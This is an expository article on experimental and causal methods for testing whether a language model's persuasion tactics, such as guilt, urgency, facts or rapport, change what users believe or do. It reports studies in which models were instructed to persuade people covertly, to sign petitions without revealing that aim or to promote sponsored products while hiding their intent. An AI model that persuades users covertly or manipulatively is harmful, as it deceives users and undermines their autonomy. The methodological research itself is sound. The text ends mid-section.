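# Causal designs for showing that a conversational tactic changes user behavior

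## Why finding a tactic in a transcript does not show that it worked

A conversational tactic is a recognizable way of trying to influence the other person in a conversation. A fundraiser who mentions the children going hungry tonight is using guilt, and a salesman whose offer ends at midnight is using urgency. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use the same kinds of tactics, including flattery, pressure, and piling up facts. Researchers can count how often a tactic appears in a transcript, but the count doesn't show whether the tactic changed what the user believed or did, and it can easily mislead.

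### How people and models label transcripts

Labeling starts with a codebook, a list of tactics with definitions and examples. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired crowd workers online and had one try to persuade the other to donate part of the task's pay to Save the Children. Four research assistants then labeled 300 of the 1,017 conversations, sentence by sentence, with ten persuasion strategies. They practiced until their agreement passed 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

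Researchers cannot code a million chatbot logs by hand, so they increasingly have a language model apply the codebook. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had a model look for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and false urgency, and checked its labels against about 5,400 human annotations. How often a cue appeared did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday advice, found that model replies were denser in persuasion than human replies on Reddit to the same topics. The audit's conversations were simulated, so there was no human user whose mind could change.

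Errors in machine labels carry over into any analysis that uses the labels. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, used 18 models to repeat 37 labeling tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Even the strongest models led to a wrong statistical conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, more often by missing a real difference than by finding one that didn't exist. Better models and more human checking should reduce that figure, but even correct labels would show only that a tactic was used, not that it changed the user's behavior.

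### What it means for a tactic to work

Claiming that guilt worked on a particular user means comparing two conversations, only one of which took place. The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced a notation for this comparison in 1923, and Donald Rubin developed it from the 1970s on (*A Survey of Causal Inference Frameworks*, 2022). Each user has two potential outcomes: what they would do if the model used guilt, and what they would do if it did not.

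Take uptake as the outcome, meaning that the user does or accepts what the model was pushing for. Let Y be 1 for uptake and 0 otherwise. Then Yᵢ(1) is what user i would do with guilt, Yᵢ(0) is what user i would do without it, and the effect of guilt on that user is

Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0).

The difference is 1 if guilt tips the user into agreeing, −1 if it drives away a user who would have agreed, and 0 if it makes no difference. Nobody can ever calculate it for a single person, because at least one of the two values is always missing. Researchers therefore settle for an average over many people. The average treatment effect is the mean difference in outcome if everyone got guilt rather than no one:

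ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E stands for the average over all users. An effect of 5 percentage points means that guilt would win over five more users in every hundred, on balance. Some of the hundred may still have walked away because of it.

A pile of transcripts offers a different quantity. Let T be 1 when the model used guilt and 0 when it did not. An analyst can compute

E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0],

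the uptake rate among users who got guilt minus the rate among users who did not. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) gives this difference its usual name, the "naive" estimator. It equals the average treatment effect only if the two sets of users would have behaved alike under the same treatment. Confounding is the distortion that arises when something influences both whether the model uses the tactic and what the user does.

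Random assignment removes it. If a coin flip decides who gets guilt, the user's mood, stubbornness and bank balance have no say in the matter, and both groups contain about the same mix of people. In notation, T is independent of the pair Y(0), Y(1). It follows that E[Y | T = 1] equals E[Y(1)] and E[Y | T = 0] equals E[Y(0)], so the simple difference between the groups estimates the average treatment effect. Luck can still make the groups uneven, but less and less as the number of users grows. (The argument also assumes that one user's outcome does not depend on what the model said to another.)

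### Why tactics turn up where persuasion is failing

People don't choose tactics at random in ordinary conversation. A persuader may try guilt right after hearing "I'm not sure" but has little need for it when the other person doesn't resist. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, give the example of counselors who say "you're welcome" right after a client thanks them. The phrase is associated with satisfied clients, but it would be silly to train counselors to say it more. The same problem arises in medicine when doctors reserve a drug for the sickest patients, who are likely to do worse anyway. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a primer for new researchers, calls this confounding by indication.

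Language models react to the user too, and researchers are training them to do it better. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models trying to persuade other models, found that no strategy was best in every context, and introduced a method for training a model to choose one that suits the context. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) uses a training setup that also hides the other side's type of resistance, so the persuader has to infer it from the dialogue. As a model gets better at this, its choice of tactics will depend more closely on the user's reluctance. Raw comparisons of its transcripts should then become less reliable evidence of whether a tactic worked, even if the tactics are labeled accurately.

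Users also differ before the conversation starts. In the charity conversations, Wang and colleagues found that donors scored higher than non-donors on agreeableness and on caring about others. Of the ten strategies, only telling the other person how the donation works had a significant overall association with giving. Wang and colleagues suggested that clear instructions may make giving easier, or that people who already meant to give may have asked how.

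Circumstances, like personality, can make a tactic look more effective than it is. Zhang and colleagues studied Crisis Text Line, a counseling service that runs by text message, and found that 75% of conversations between midnight and 6 a.m. reached a proper close, against 68% between noon and 6 p.m. Any habit more common among night-shift counselors would therefore be associated with more proper closes, even if it had no effect. Counselors' positive language was associated with better ratings, but the association largely disappeared when Zhang and colleagues compared counselors within the same shift and measured tone in one set of conversations and outcomes in another.

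Then there is length. Suppose a model uses guilt in one reply out of ten, quite at random and whoever the user is. A conversation with three replies has a 27% chance of containing guilt somewhere, and one with fifteen replies has a 79% chance. Sorting conversations by whether guilt ever appeared is therefore partly sorting them by length, and length is tangled up with resistance. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, found that challengers who had replied five times in a back-and-forth with the original poster succeeded about once in 3,000 cases. Among 129 cases with six or more replies there was no success at all. Almost any tactic would look useless in exchanges like those, simply for having had more chances to appear. (Tan and colleagues make no causal claim about their patterns.)

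Conversation length can also make a tactic look more effective than it is. At Crisis Text Line, conversations that closed properly averaged 28.4 messages, while those the texter abandoned averaged 20.0, because leaving early makes a conversation shorter. The direction of the bias may be hard to predict. *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (2020) points out that an overly long conversation may come from a counselor who fails to move things forward or from a texter who was reluctant from the start.

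### A helpful tactic that looks harmful

An invented example shows how large the distortion can get. A model talks to 1,000 users, of whom 500 are willing to do what it wants and 500 are reluctant. When the model doesn't use guilt, 80% of the willing users and 20% of the reluctant ones comply. Guilt raises these rates to 85% and 25%, an average treatment effect of 5 percentage points, so it helps the persuader.

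However, the model uses guilt more often with reluctant users, because willing users seldom need it. It uses guilt with 100 of the willing users (20%) and 400 of the reluctant ones (80%). Uptake is then as follows.

| Users | With guilt | Without guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Willing | 85 of 100 (85%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Reluctant | 100 of 400 (25%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| All | 185 of 500 (37%) | 340 of 500 (68%) |

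An analyst who has only the bottom row sees 37% uptake with guilt and 68% without, and reports that guilt lowers uptake by 31 percentage points. The labels and arithmetic are correct, but the people in the guilt group were mostly reluctant to begin with, while those in the other group were mostly willing.

It is possible to say exactly how much of the 31 points comes from where. Had the model never used guilt, the 500 users who got it would have had an uptake of 32%: 80 of the 100 willing people and 80 of the 400 reluctant ones. The other 500 had 68%. The gap before guilt does anything is thus −36 points, and guilt adds 5. In notation,

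E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0] = (E[Y(1) | T = 1] − E[Y(0) | T = 1]) + (E[Y(0) | T = 1] − E[Y(0) | T = 0]),

or −31 = 5 − 36. The first bracket is the effect of guilt on the people who received it. The second is selection bias, the difference between the two groups that would have existed anyway. Zhang and colleagues split the gap between two counselors in the same manner.

Having data on a million users instead of a thousand would not correct the estimate. The rates would still be 37% and 68%, only with narrower error bars. Randomly assigning guilt to half of the 1,000 users would correct it, because each half would have about 250 willing and 250 reluctant people. Expected uptake would then be 55% with guilt and 50% without, a difference equal to guilt's 5-point effect.

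The analyst could also recover them by comparing willing users only with willing users and reluctant users only with reluctant users, as the first two rows of the table do. That requires knowing who was willing, which a log does not record. Companies record many other things about their users, but in *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) could not reliably recover the true effects of Facebook advertising even with more than 5,000 facts about each user.

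### Guilt in 1,017 charity conversations

A pattern very like the bottom row of that table appears in real data. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, returned to the charity conversations of Wang and colleagues and labeled all 1,017 of them. The persuaders were people, not models, but the inference is the same.

Three open-weight language models from different developers each labeled all 10,600 persuader turns. Each model saw the turn with up to five earlier ones, chose one of 11 categories of persuasion (or a category for greetings and other housekeeping), and then picked a specific strategy within it, from a scheme of 41 strategies. On the specific strategies, the three models agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.38 and 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An expert who reviewed 100 of the main model's labels accepted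 84.

A statistical model that used only the presence or absence of each category barely predicted who gave, with a pseudo R² of about 0.015. This is a rough counterpart to the share of variance explained, and it runs from 0, for a model no better than predicting the same chance for everybody, toward 1. The low figure does not prove that tactics hardly matter. Most conversations contained most of the common categories, so presence or absence did little to distinguish one conversation from another. Selection can also hide a real effect as easily as it can create a false one. If persuaders save a strong tactic for hard cases, the tactic's benefit and the difficulty of those cases may cancel out in the data.

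Of the 22 strategies common enough to test one by one, only guilt was associated with significantly less giving. People donated in 34 of the 104 conversations that contained guilt (32.7%) and in 511 of the 913 that did not (56.0%), a gap of 23 percentage points. A typical guilt appeal, made after a remark about hungry children, was "Don't you want to help stop that?"

One explanation is that guilt backfires. Petrova and colleagues cite the theory of reactance, according to which people resist when their freedom of choice is threatened. They also raise another possible explanation, that persuaders turned to guilt when the other person was already refusing.

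The same percentages fit both explanations, so they cannot show which is correct. If 80% of willing people and 20% of reluctant people donate, as in the invented example, then a donation rate of 56% without guilt means that 60% of those people were willing. If the guilt group was also 60% willing, guilt lowered its donation rate by 23 points. But if only 13% of the guilt group was willing, guilt could have raised giving by 5 points among both willing and reluctant people, and the group's rate would still be 32.7%.

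Wang and colleagues randomly assigned the roles of persuader and persuadee, so persuaders could not choose an easy target. This does not show that a tactic worked, because each persuader still read the replies during the chat and decided what to try next.

When guilt first appeared early in a conversation, 45.9% of people gave, compared with 34.3% when it first appeared in the middle and 15.6% when it first appeared late. Only the late group differed significantly from conversations without guilt. This pattern would be expected if guilt is a last resort, but also if guilt reduced giving most when used just before the decision. Even in the early group, which had only 37 conversations, the rate was ten points lower than in conversations without guilt.

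Guilt remained a negative predictor after Petrova and colleagues controlled for how positive and how interested the other person sounded. But those scores average over the whole conversation, including replies that came after the guilt, so they mix the person's starting attitude with any effect guilt had on it. All three labeling models found a gap of about 23 points, which is good evidence that the gap doesn't come from one model mislabeling guilt. But because all three labeled the same conversations, their agreement does little to rule out the possibility that the gap reflects when persuaders chose to use guilt.

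Experiments from outside the corpus make it less likely that guilt backfires in general. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *When guilt works*, pooled 26 studies with 7,512 participants that compared a guilt appeal with a neutral control. Guilt had a small positive effect on average, 0.19 standard deviations over all outcomes and 0.16 on behavior. The effect was 0.08 when the appeal blamed the person for the suffering and 0.36 when it only described the suffering. So it seems likely that a good part of the 23 points comes from persuaders using guilt on people who were already saying no. The pooled studies can't show how much, because an accusing question in a live chat is quite different from the average appeal they tested, and it may well backfire.

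To test whether a tactic works, researchers need to control whether it appears, rather than letting that depend on the user's resistance. They can use ablation, which means removing or weakening the tactic while trying to keep the rest of the model's behavior the same, and then randomly assign people to the model with or without the tactic. They can also randomize the tactic turn by turn within a conversation and look at what the user does soon afterwards. Counterfactual replay restarts a recorded conversation from a chosen point with one message changed and compares how it continues. When testing the tactic on real people would be too expensive or risky, a language model can play the user, provided that its reactions resemble those of people closely enough.

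## Choosing the comparison and the outcome

A researcher has to specify which tactic to test and when the model uses it, what the model does instead in the comparison group, who the users are, what counts as success, and how long after the conversation to measure it. "Does guilt work?" is too vague for any of these designs to answer, but an experiment can test whether, among British adults who at first decline to sign a petition, a chatbot that replies with a guilt appeal gets more signatures by the end of the session than the same chatbot replying without one.

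The measured effect of a tactic can depend on which users are compared. A guilt appeal in the opening message reaches every user, but one made after a refusal reaches only those who refuse, so averaging over all users dilutes its effect. If 40% of users refuse at first and the appeal raises signing among them by 5 percentage points, the difference across all users is only 2 points, which a study could easily miss. Comparing only the users who refused is valid here because the refusal comes before the appeal and the two versions of the chatbot behave identically until then.

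### What to compare the tactic with

In an invented experiment, researchers randomly assign users to five arms, meaning versions of the conversation, and count how many sign a petition.

| Arm | Users who sign |
|---|---|
| No conversation | 20% |
| Chat about recycling | 22% |
| Persuasion without guilt | 35% |
| Persuasion with guilt | 38% |
| Persuasion with urgency instead of guilt | 37% |

A chatbot conversation that uses guilt beats no conversation by 18 points. This difference is a poor measure of guilt's effect because it includes the effects of everything else about the conversation, such as the arguments, the friendly tone and the few minutes spent with a chatbot. It may still be the number a charity wants when deciding whether to put the chatbot on its website.

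The chat about recycling is an active control, an arm in which users also talk to a model but the model doesn't try to persuade them. Compared with this control, the persuasive chatbot with guilt gains 16 points, a figure that excludes the effect of merely chatting with a machine. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used this kind of control in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared language models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. But the 16 points are the effect of the whole persuasion attempt, and 13 of them would have occurred without guilt.

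Only comparing guilt with persuasion that doesn't use guilt isolates the tactic's effect, which is 3 points. Guilt and urgency differ by 1 point. That difference helps someone choose between them but doesn't show that either works, because two useless tactics would also have similar results, and guilt would look effective next to a tactic that drove people away.

The comparison that isolates the tactic usually has the smallest difference. With 1,000 users in each arm, a 95% confidence interval around these differences extends about 4 points either way. An experiment of that size would easily detect the 16-point difference but could well miss the 3-point one.

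Published estimates also depend on the comparison. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that models told to argue from facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points relative to people who had no persuasive conversation, but by only about 2.3 points more than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Treating 10.6 points as the effect of using facts would overstate it more than fourfold. Even the 2.3 points are the effect of asking for more facts rather than of using facts at all, because the models without that instruction could use them too.

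Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, got a clean comparison by testing a change made outside the model. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy, and varied only what the survey page disclosed. The server running the chatbot never received the participant's assigned condition, so the chatbot could not adapt to it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure, by 13.1 with a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and by 6.3 when the same label also disclosed the chatbot's persuasive goal and instructions. The two labels were otherwise identical, so the added text accounts for the drop. However, that text revealed the goal, the method and an order to conceal the goal together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose 60 issues on which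 chatbots had previously been especially persuasive, so their figures apply to persuadable issues, not politics in general.

### From saying to doing

A stated belief is the easiest outcome to measure. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to the model, and rate it again. Comparing each person's two ratings removes much of the noise, so a study can detect fairly small effects. But users can change a rating without any consequence, and they may never act on it.

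Intentions are closer to behavior. A researcher can ask people whether they would sign a petition or give to a charity, but saying yes commits them to nothing. Some who say yes will lose interest when they have to enter their email address on a form.

A choice made during the study requires people to give up one thing for another. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how often shoppers selected a sponsored product. About 61% did so with a chatbot that was free to persuade, and 41% with one instructed to hide its persuasive intent. To learn whether people valued what they had picked, Salvi and colleagues let them keep it or swap it for money. When offered $1, about 35% of people in the baseline condition kept their product, which left room for the rate to rise or fall. People in the persuasion arms valued their picks at least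 as much as people who had chosen without a persuasive chatbot, which is some evidence that they weren't just humoring it.

Real acts have consequences outside the study. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the model raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus, or about 21 pence a person, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised them by 6.6% of the bonus. The sums are small, but participants could have kept the money.

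Real acts also have drawbacks as outcomes. Signing is a yes-or-no event with no "before" measurement to subtract, and detecting a small effect on it takes many participants. Researchers could measure changes in attitude instead, with fewer participants, if the tactics that change minds most were also the ones that get people to act.

### Petitions, donations and changed minds

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether they are. They ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, and collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each experiment used eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs.

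Participants first rated their support for a petition and for the organization behind it. They then talked with a leading language model for about seven minutes on average. In the treatment arms, the model had instructions to get them to sign the petition without revealing this aim. About a fifth were in an active control group and discussed a neutral topic, such as fluoride or recycling. Everyone then rated the petition and the organization again and could sign the petition by entering a name and email address and agreeing to receive emails from the organization. Participants could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

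Persuasion raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, participants in the treatment arms also donated 8 pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4, and were 11.3 points more likely to leave the money they had raised with the petition's organization when they could switch it to another charity. In the second, they were 6.1 points more likely to direct a 25-pence donation to the organization. The weakest result came from a task in which people clicked a screen up to 100 times to earn money for the cause. Persuasion added 2.3 clicks, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

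The arms also differed in the kind of persuasion the model used. In the first experiment, five models were each given three kinds of prompt: one calling for facts about the petition's issue, one calling for facts about the organization, and one drawn at random from a pool of 200. The second experiment compared eight strategies, including stirring up emotion, making a concrete plan to act, building up from small commitments to larger ones, imagining later regret, and giving facts about the issue. In a further arm, the model could combine all the other strategies in any way.

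Compared with other strategies, facts worked well for changing attitudes but poorly for getting people to sign the petition. In the first experiment, prompts asking for facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for the random prompts, but they raised signing by about 12 and 13 points, respectively. In the second, facts again ranked among the best strategies for changing attitudes but came last of the eight for signing, at 16.2 points. The combined strategy raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by concrete plans at 21.2 and growing commitments at 20.6.

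Facts came last of the eight strategies but still raised signing by 16.2 points compared with a chat about something like recycling, which is a large effect. The second experiment had no arm in which the model tried to persuade people without any particular strategy, so we don't know how much facts, or any of the other seven strategies, added to ordinary persuasion. The experiment does show that replacing one strategy with another could change the result by up to 7.5 points.

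### How much 15 conditions can show

Hackenburg and colleagues also plotted each arm's effect on petition support against its effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. It would have been close to 1 if the arms that raised support most had also raised signing most.

Both correlations are close to zero, but although the experiments had thousands of participants, the correlations are calculated from only 15 data points in the first and eight in the second. Fisher's standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.47 to 0.55 for the first correlation and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Pooling them narrows the interval only to about −0.37 to 0.51. The data rule out a very strong correlation between the two kinds of effect in the first experiment, but they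 don't rule out a moderate one in either.

Noise in the data points also pulls a correlation toward zero. If the first experiment divided its treated participants evenly, each combination had about 430 people, and chance could shift its signing rate by 4 or 5 percentage points. The second experiment had about 1,000 people per strategy, and the strategies' effects on signing differed by more than chance would explain (χ² = 22.4 on 7 degrees of freedom). Still, about a third of the variation between strategies was noise, by a rough calculation from that statistic.

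The results for facts are better evidence that a tactic can affect attitudes and actions differently, because they compare large randomized groups directly. In the second experiment, facts about the issue produced about 4 points less signing than the average of the other seven strategies. Even on cautious assumptions, that difference is more than twice its standard error, and Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered the analysis. But facts are only one kind of tactic, so an experimenter testing guilt can't conclude from this result that guilt's effects on attitudes and actions are unrelated, only that measuring attitudes alone would be risky.

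A plausible reason for the split is that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. Supporters have little room to become more convinced, but they may never have gotten around to signing. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the choice of participants can determine which tactic works better. Facts may be more effective among skeptics, and a concrete plan among people who already agree.

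The correlation is also across arms, so it doesn't show whether the participants who changed their minds were the ones who signed. All the acts were small, and the researchers paid the participants to chat, so the results may not carry over to acts such as vaccination or a large donation.

### When participants guess the purpose

Participants who answer a question about a policy, hear a chatbot argue for it, and then answer the same question again can guess what the researchers are looking for. If they change their answers to fit what they think the researchers expect, psychologists call this a demand effect. Self-reports seem especially vulnerable because moving a slider takes little effort.

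Demand biases the estimate only if it differs between arms. Let d₁ be the average shift that participants' guesses cause in the arm with the tactic, and d₀ the shift in the comparison arm. Then

measured difference = true effect + (d₁ − d₀).

If the comparison arm talked about recycling, d₀ is probably near zero, because those participants have had no hint that anyone wants them to support nuclear disarmament. Anything the persuaded group does just to please the researchers is then counted as persuasion. If both arms heard a chatbot argue for disarmament and only one heard a guilt appeal, most people in both will make the same guess about what the researchers want, and most of the bias cancels out. So the comparison that isolates the tactic also protects well against demand effects, though it could still fail if the guilt appeal is so blatant that it reveals the study's purpose to one arm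 only.

Researchers have measured demand effects by creating them on purpose. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) did this with 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger. Telling participants that the researchers expected a higher or lower response than usual shifted behavior by 0.13 standard deviations on average. Telling them that a higher or lower response would do the researchers a favor shifted it by 0.6 standard deviations on average. Few persuasion studies make such an explicit request, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide for them.

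Other online experiments found even less evidence of demand effects. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the purpose. This did not change the treatment effects. Offering money for answers that fit the hypothesis altered some results but made no detectable difference on average. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, ran a similar test with 2,252 people on Prolific, where most of the chatbot studies recruited their participants. In one experiment, participants divided a dollar with a stranger. Some had read that the researchers expected generosity, and 57% of this group believed that was the hypothesis, compared with 14% of the control group. The group that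 had read this gave 35 cents on average and the control group gave 32, a difference that chance could explain. Judgments about a moral dilemma and attitudes toward a social group didn't shift significantly either.

Older research gives more reason to worry about participants knowing the hypothesis. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 results from 52 studies, most of them in person with students. Participants who learned the hypothesis moved toward it by 0.21 standard deviations on average. But the likely range for a new study ran from 0.89 toward the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it, so knowing the hypothesis can hide a real effect or produce a false one.

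On a 100-point attitude scale like the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used, 0.13 standard deviations is about 3 points. A demand effect of that size could not explain a 12-point change of opinion, but it could easily exceed the difference between two tactics if it affected only one arm. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case of demand that differs between arms by asking one group to aim high as a favor and the other to aim low. These requests could not erase or reverse real effects, but in large online samples they did create a difference where there was none. The same could happen in a comparison of two tactics that work about equally well.

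Participants' knowledge of the chatbot's goal seems to matter more than their knowledge of what the researcher expects. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the chatbot's goal, opinion change fell by about half. It should have risen if participants mainly wanted to please the researcher, so a more natural explanation is that people trust a speaker less once they know it is arguing for a side. In the shopping experiment, Salvi and colleagues labeled the sponsored products and warned people that the chatbot would promote some of them, but selection of those products fell by only 5.7 points, which was not a significant drop. The strength of the reaction evidently depends on the setting. An experiment that discloses the chatbot's purpose may underestimate the chatbot's effect on users who don't know that purpose.

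One remedy is to measure acts that require participants to give something up. A person may move a slider to be helpful but is less likely to share an email address or give up part of a bonus for that reason. The wish to help can still affect such acts, however. In a paid effort task, de Quidt and colleagues estimated that pleasing the experimenter was worth as much to participants as a 20% increase in the pay rate.

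Researchers can also disguise the study's purpose by placing the key question among unrelated ones or giving a cover story. Mummolo and Peterson cite a study of racial attitudes whose participants were told it was about people and places in the news. Asking for an attitude both before and after the chat weakens any disguise, because the repeated question hints at the topic. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) largely dismissed that worry and recommended asking twice to improve precision. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that their evidence came from six experiments on convenience samples of fairly professional survey takers. Researchers could ask some participants only afterwards and check whether the effect is the same. Any disguise involves some deception, so participants should learn the truth at the end, as they did in the petition experiments.

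Where doubt about demand effects remains, researchers can bound the bias by running each arm twice, once with a hint that they expect high responses and once with a hint that they expect low ones. The tactic arm's result under the low hint minus the comparison arm's result under the high hint gives a lower bound on the effect. Swapping the hints gives an upper bound. The bounds hold if the hints shift responses at least as much as participants' own guesses about what the researchers expect would have. The method requires four groups instead of two. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), a recent review, concludes that good design is normally enough without such bounds.

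Measuring the outcome weeks later also helps, mainly because many effects fade. By then, participants have less reason to act as they think the researchers want, although some may remember their earlier answer and repeat it to be consistent.

### How long to wait

Two studies of political persuasion surveyed their participants again later. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the same issues a month after their conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained, depending on which of two sets of conversations they analyzed. They included only people who answered both times, so that differences in who responded would not be mistaken for changes in opinion.

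In September 2026, in a follow-up to the contest with expert persuaders, 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again, between five and ten months after their conversations and typically after ten. Among conversations rated both times, the language models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues had not preregistered this follow-up, but participants in the AI and human arms returned at similar rates, and the models' lead remained after corrections for dropout.

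The two results can't be combined into a single curve because the studies used different models, issues and prompts, but they suggest that the fading slows down. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% every month, only 1% would be left after five months and practically nothing after ten. Most of the loss probably comes early, and a small part of the effect lasts. Its persistence is also evidence that demand effects aren't the whole explanation, since few people would pretend to be persuaded out of politeness for most of a year.

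Such fading makes the lasting effect of a single tactic hard to detect. If guilt adds 3 points on the day and fades like the models' overall effect, about 0.4 points would remain after ten months, which no affordable study is likely to find. Finding no difference between two tactics after so long is very weak evidence that they had the same effect at first, so it makes more sense to follow up after days or weeks.

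How much the fading matters depends on the outcome. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Neither the model nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this second decision, but the charity had already received the first donations. For a purchase, a payment or a signature, the outcome to record is the act itself, at the time the user can take it. For a vote, the attitude has to last until election day, so a rating taken a minute after the chat will overstate the effect.

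## Building a version of the model without the tactic

To ablate a tactic, researchers write a rule for recognizing it and build a version of the model that doesn't use it. Before randomly assigning users to one version or the other, they run a manipulation check to measure whether the two versions differ in the tactic as intended and in little else. Building the second version is the hard part, because removing one way of persuading people tends to change the model in other ways too.

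A labeler must be able to apply the rule to the text of a message. "States or implies that someone will suffer if the user declines" is a better rule than "makes the user feel guilty", which describes a reaction the labeler can't see. Even the better rule needs examples of messages that count and messages that don't. "Children are going hungry tonight" describes suffering without connecting it to the user's decision, and the rule has to specify whether that counts. Peng and colleagues found that describing suffering works better than blaming the person, so a rule covering both would average the effects of two different tactics. Two people should label the same sample of messages before anyone builds the model. If they often disagree, nobody will be able to tell whether the ablation worked.

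### Telling the model not to use it

The cheapest method is to add a line to the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model before the conversation starts. This works with any model, including those that outsiders can use only through a company's servers, and the model still responds to each user in its own words.

However, models don't reliably obey prohibitions. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why a model told to avoid a word often produces it anyway. If the forbidden word is "Paris" and someone asks for the capital of France, the question makes the word very likely, and in the cases that fail, the instruction does little to reduce that likelihood. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) compares the problem to people's difficulty in suppressing a thought, since a model has to represent the forbidden idea to follow the instruction. Both papers study words and concepts,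 which are narrower than tactics. But if tactics behave similarly, a ban on using guilt will fail most often when the user is reluctant, because that is when the model would otherwise be most likely to use it.

Instructions can also work very well, but then a different problem may appear. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had 1,290 American adults describe a conspiracy theory they believed, rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and discuss it over three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4. In the baseline arm, the researchers instructed the model to talk participants out of the belief. In other arms, they instructed it to inform rather than persuade, or to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. In the "No Facts" arm, the model had to make clear that the theory was false without using evidence, counterarguments or reasoning.

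A language model then rated the first message of each conversation on 16 persuasion strategies, which Costello and colleagues combined into five broader scores. The table gives two of these scores, in standard deviations from the baseline arm, and the average fall in belief.

| Arm | Facts and evidence | Rapport | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 10.9 |
| Inform, don't persuade | −0.17 | −1.42 | 11.6 |
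| Short replies | −0.35 | −1.12 | 13.8 |
| No Facts | −1.90 | −0.03 | 3.8 |

The model followed the No Facts instruction closely. It made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other arms. After adjusting for starting belief, the instruction reduced debunking by about 7 points (95% interval 2.8 to 11.4).

But the model also used other tactics in place of facts. Its use of stories, analogies and examples rose by 1.83 standard deviations, and 91% of its first messages asked people to think about those affected by the events in question, such as the victims of 9/11. The 7 points therefore measure the effect of replacing facts with stories and appeals to feeling. The drop from removing facts alone would have been larger than 7 points if the stories persuaded anyone, and smaller if they annoyed people. Costello and colleagues describe "facts" here as a set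 of related features that the instruction removed together.

The other two arms are closer to an ablation of rapport. Both reduced rapport by more than a standard deviation while keeping most of the evidence, and neither detectably weakened the debunking. But each comparison could reliably detect only a difference of at least 6 or 7 points, so rapport may still contribute a little.

### Taking a tactic away or adding it

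Researchers can also start with a neutral model and add the tactic, which can give a different answer from removing it. In a hypothetical experiment, a chatbot asks people to sign a petition, and researchers control whether it uses guilt and whether it uses urgency.

| | Without urgency | With urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Without guilt | 30% sign | 36% sign |
| With guilt | 36% sign | 37% sign |

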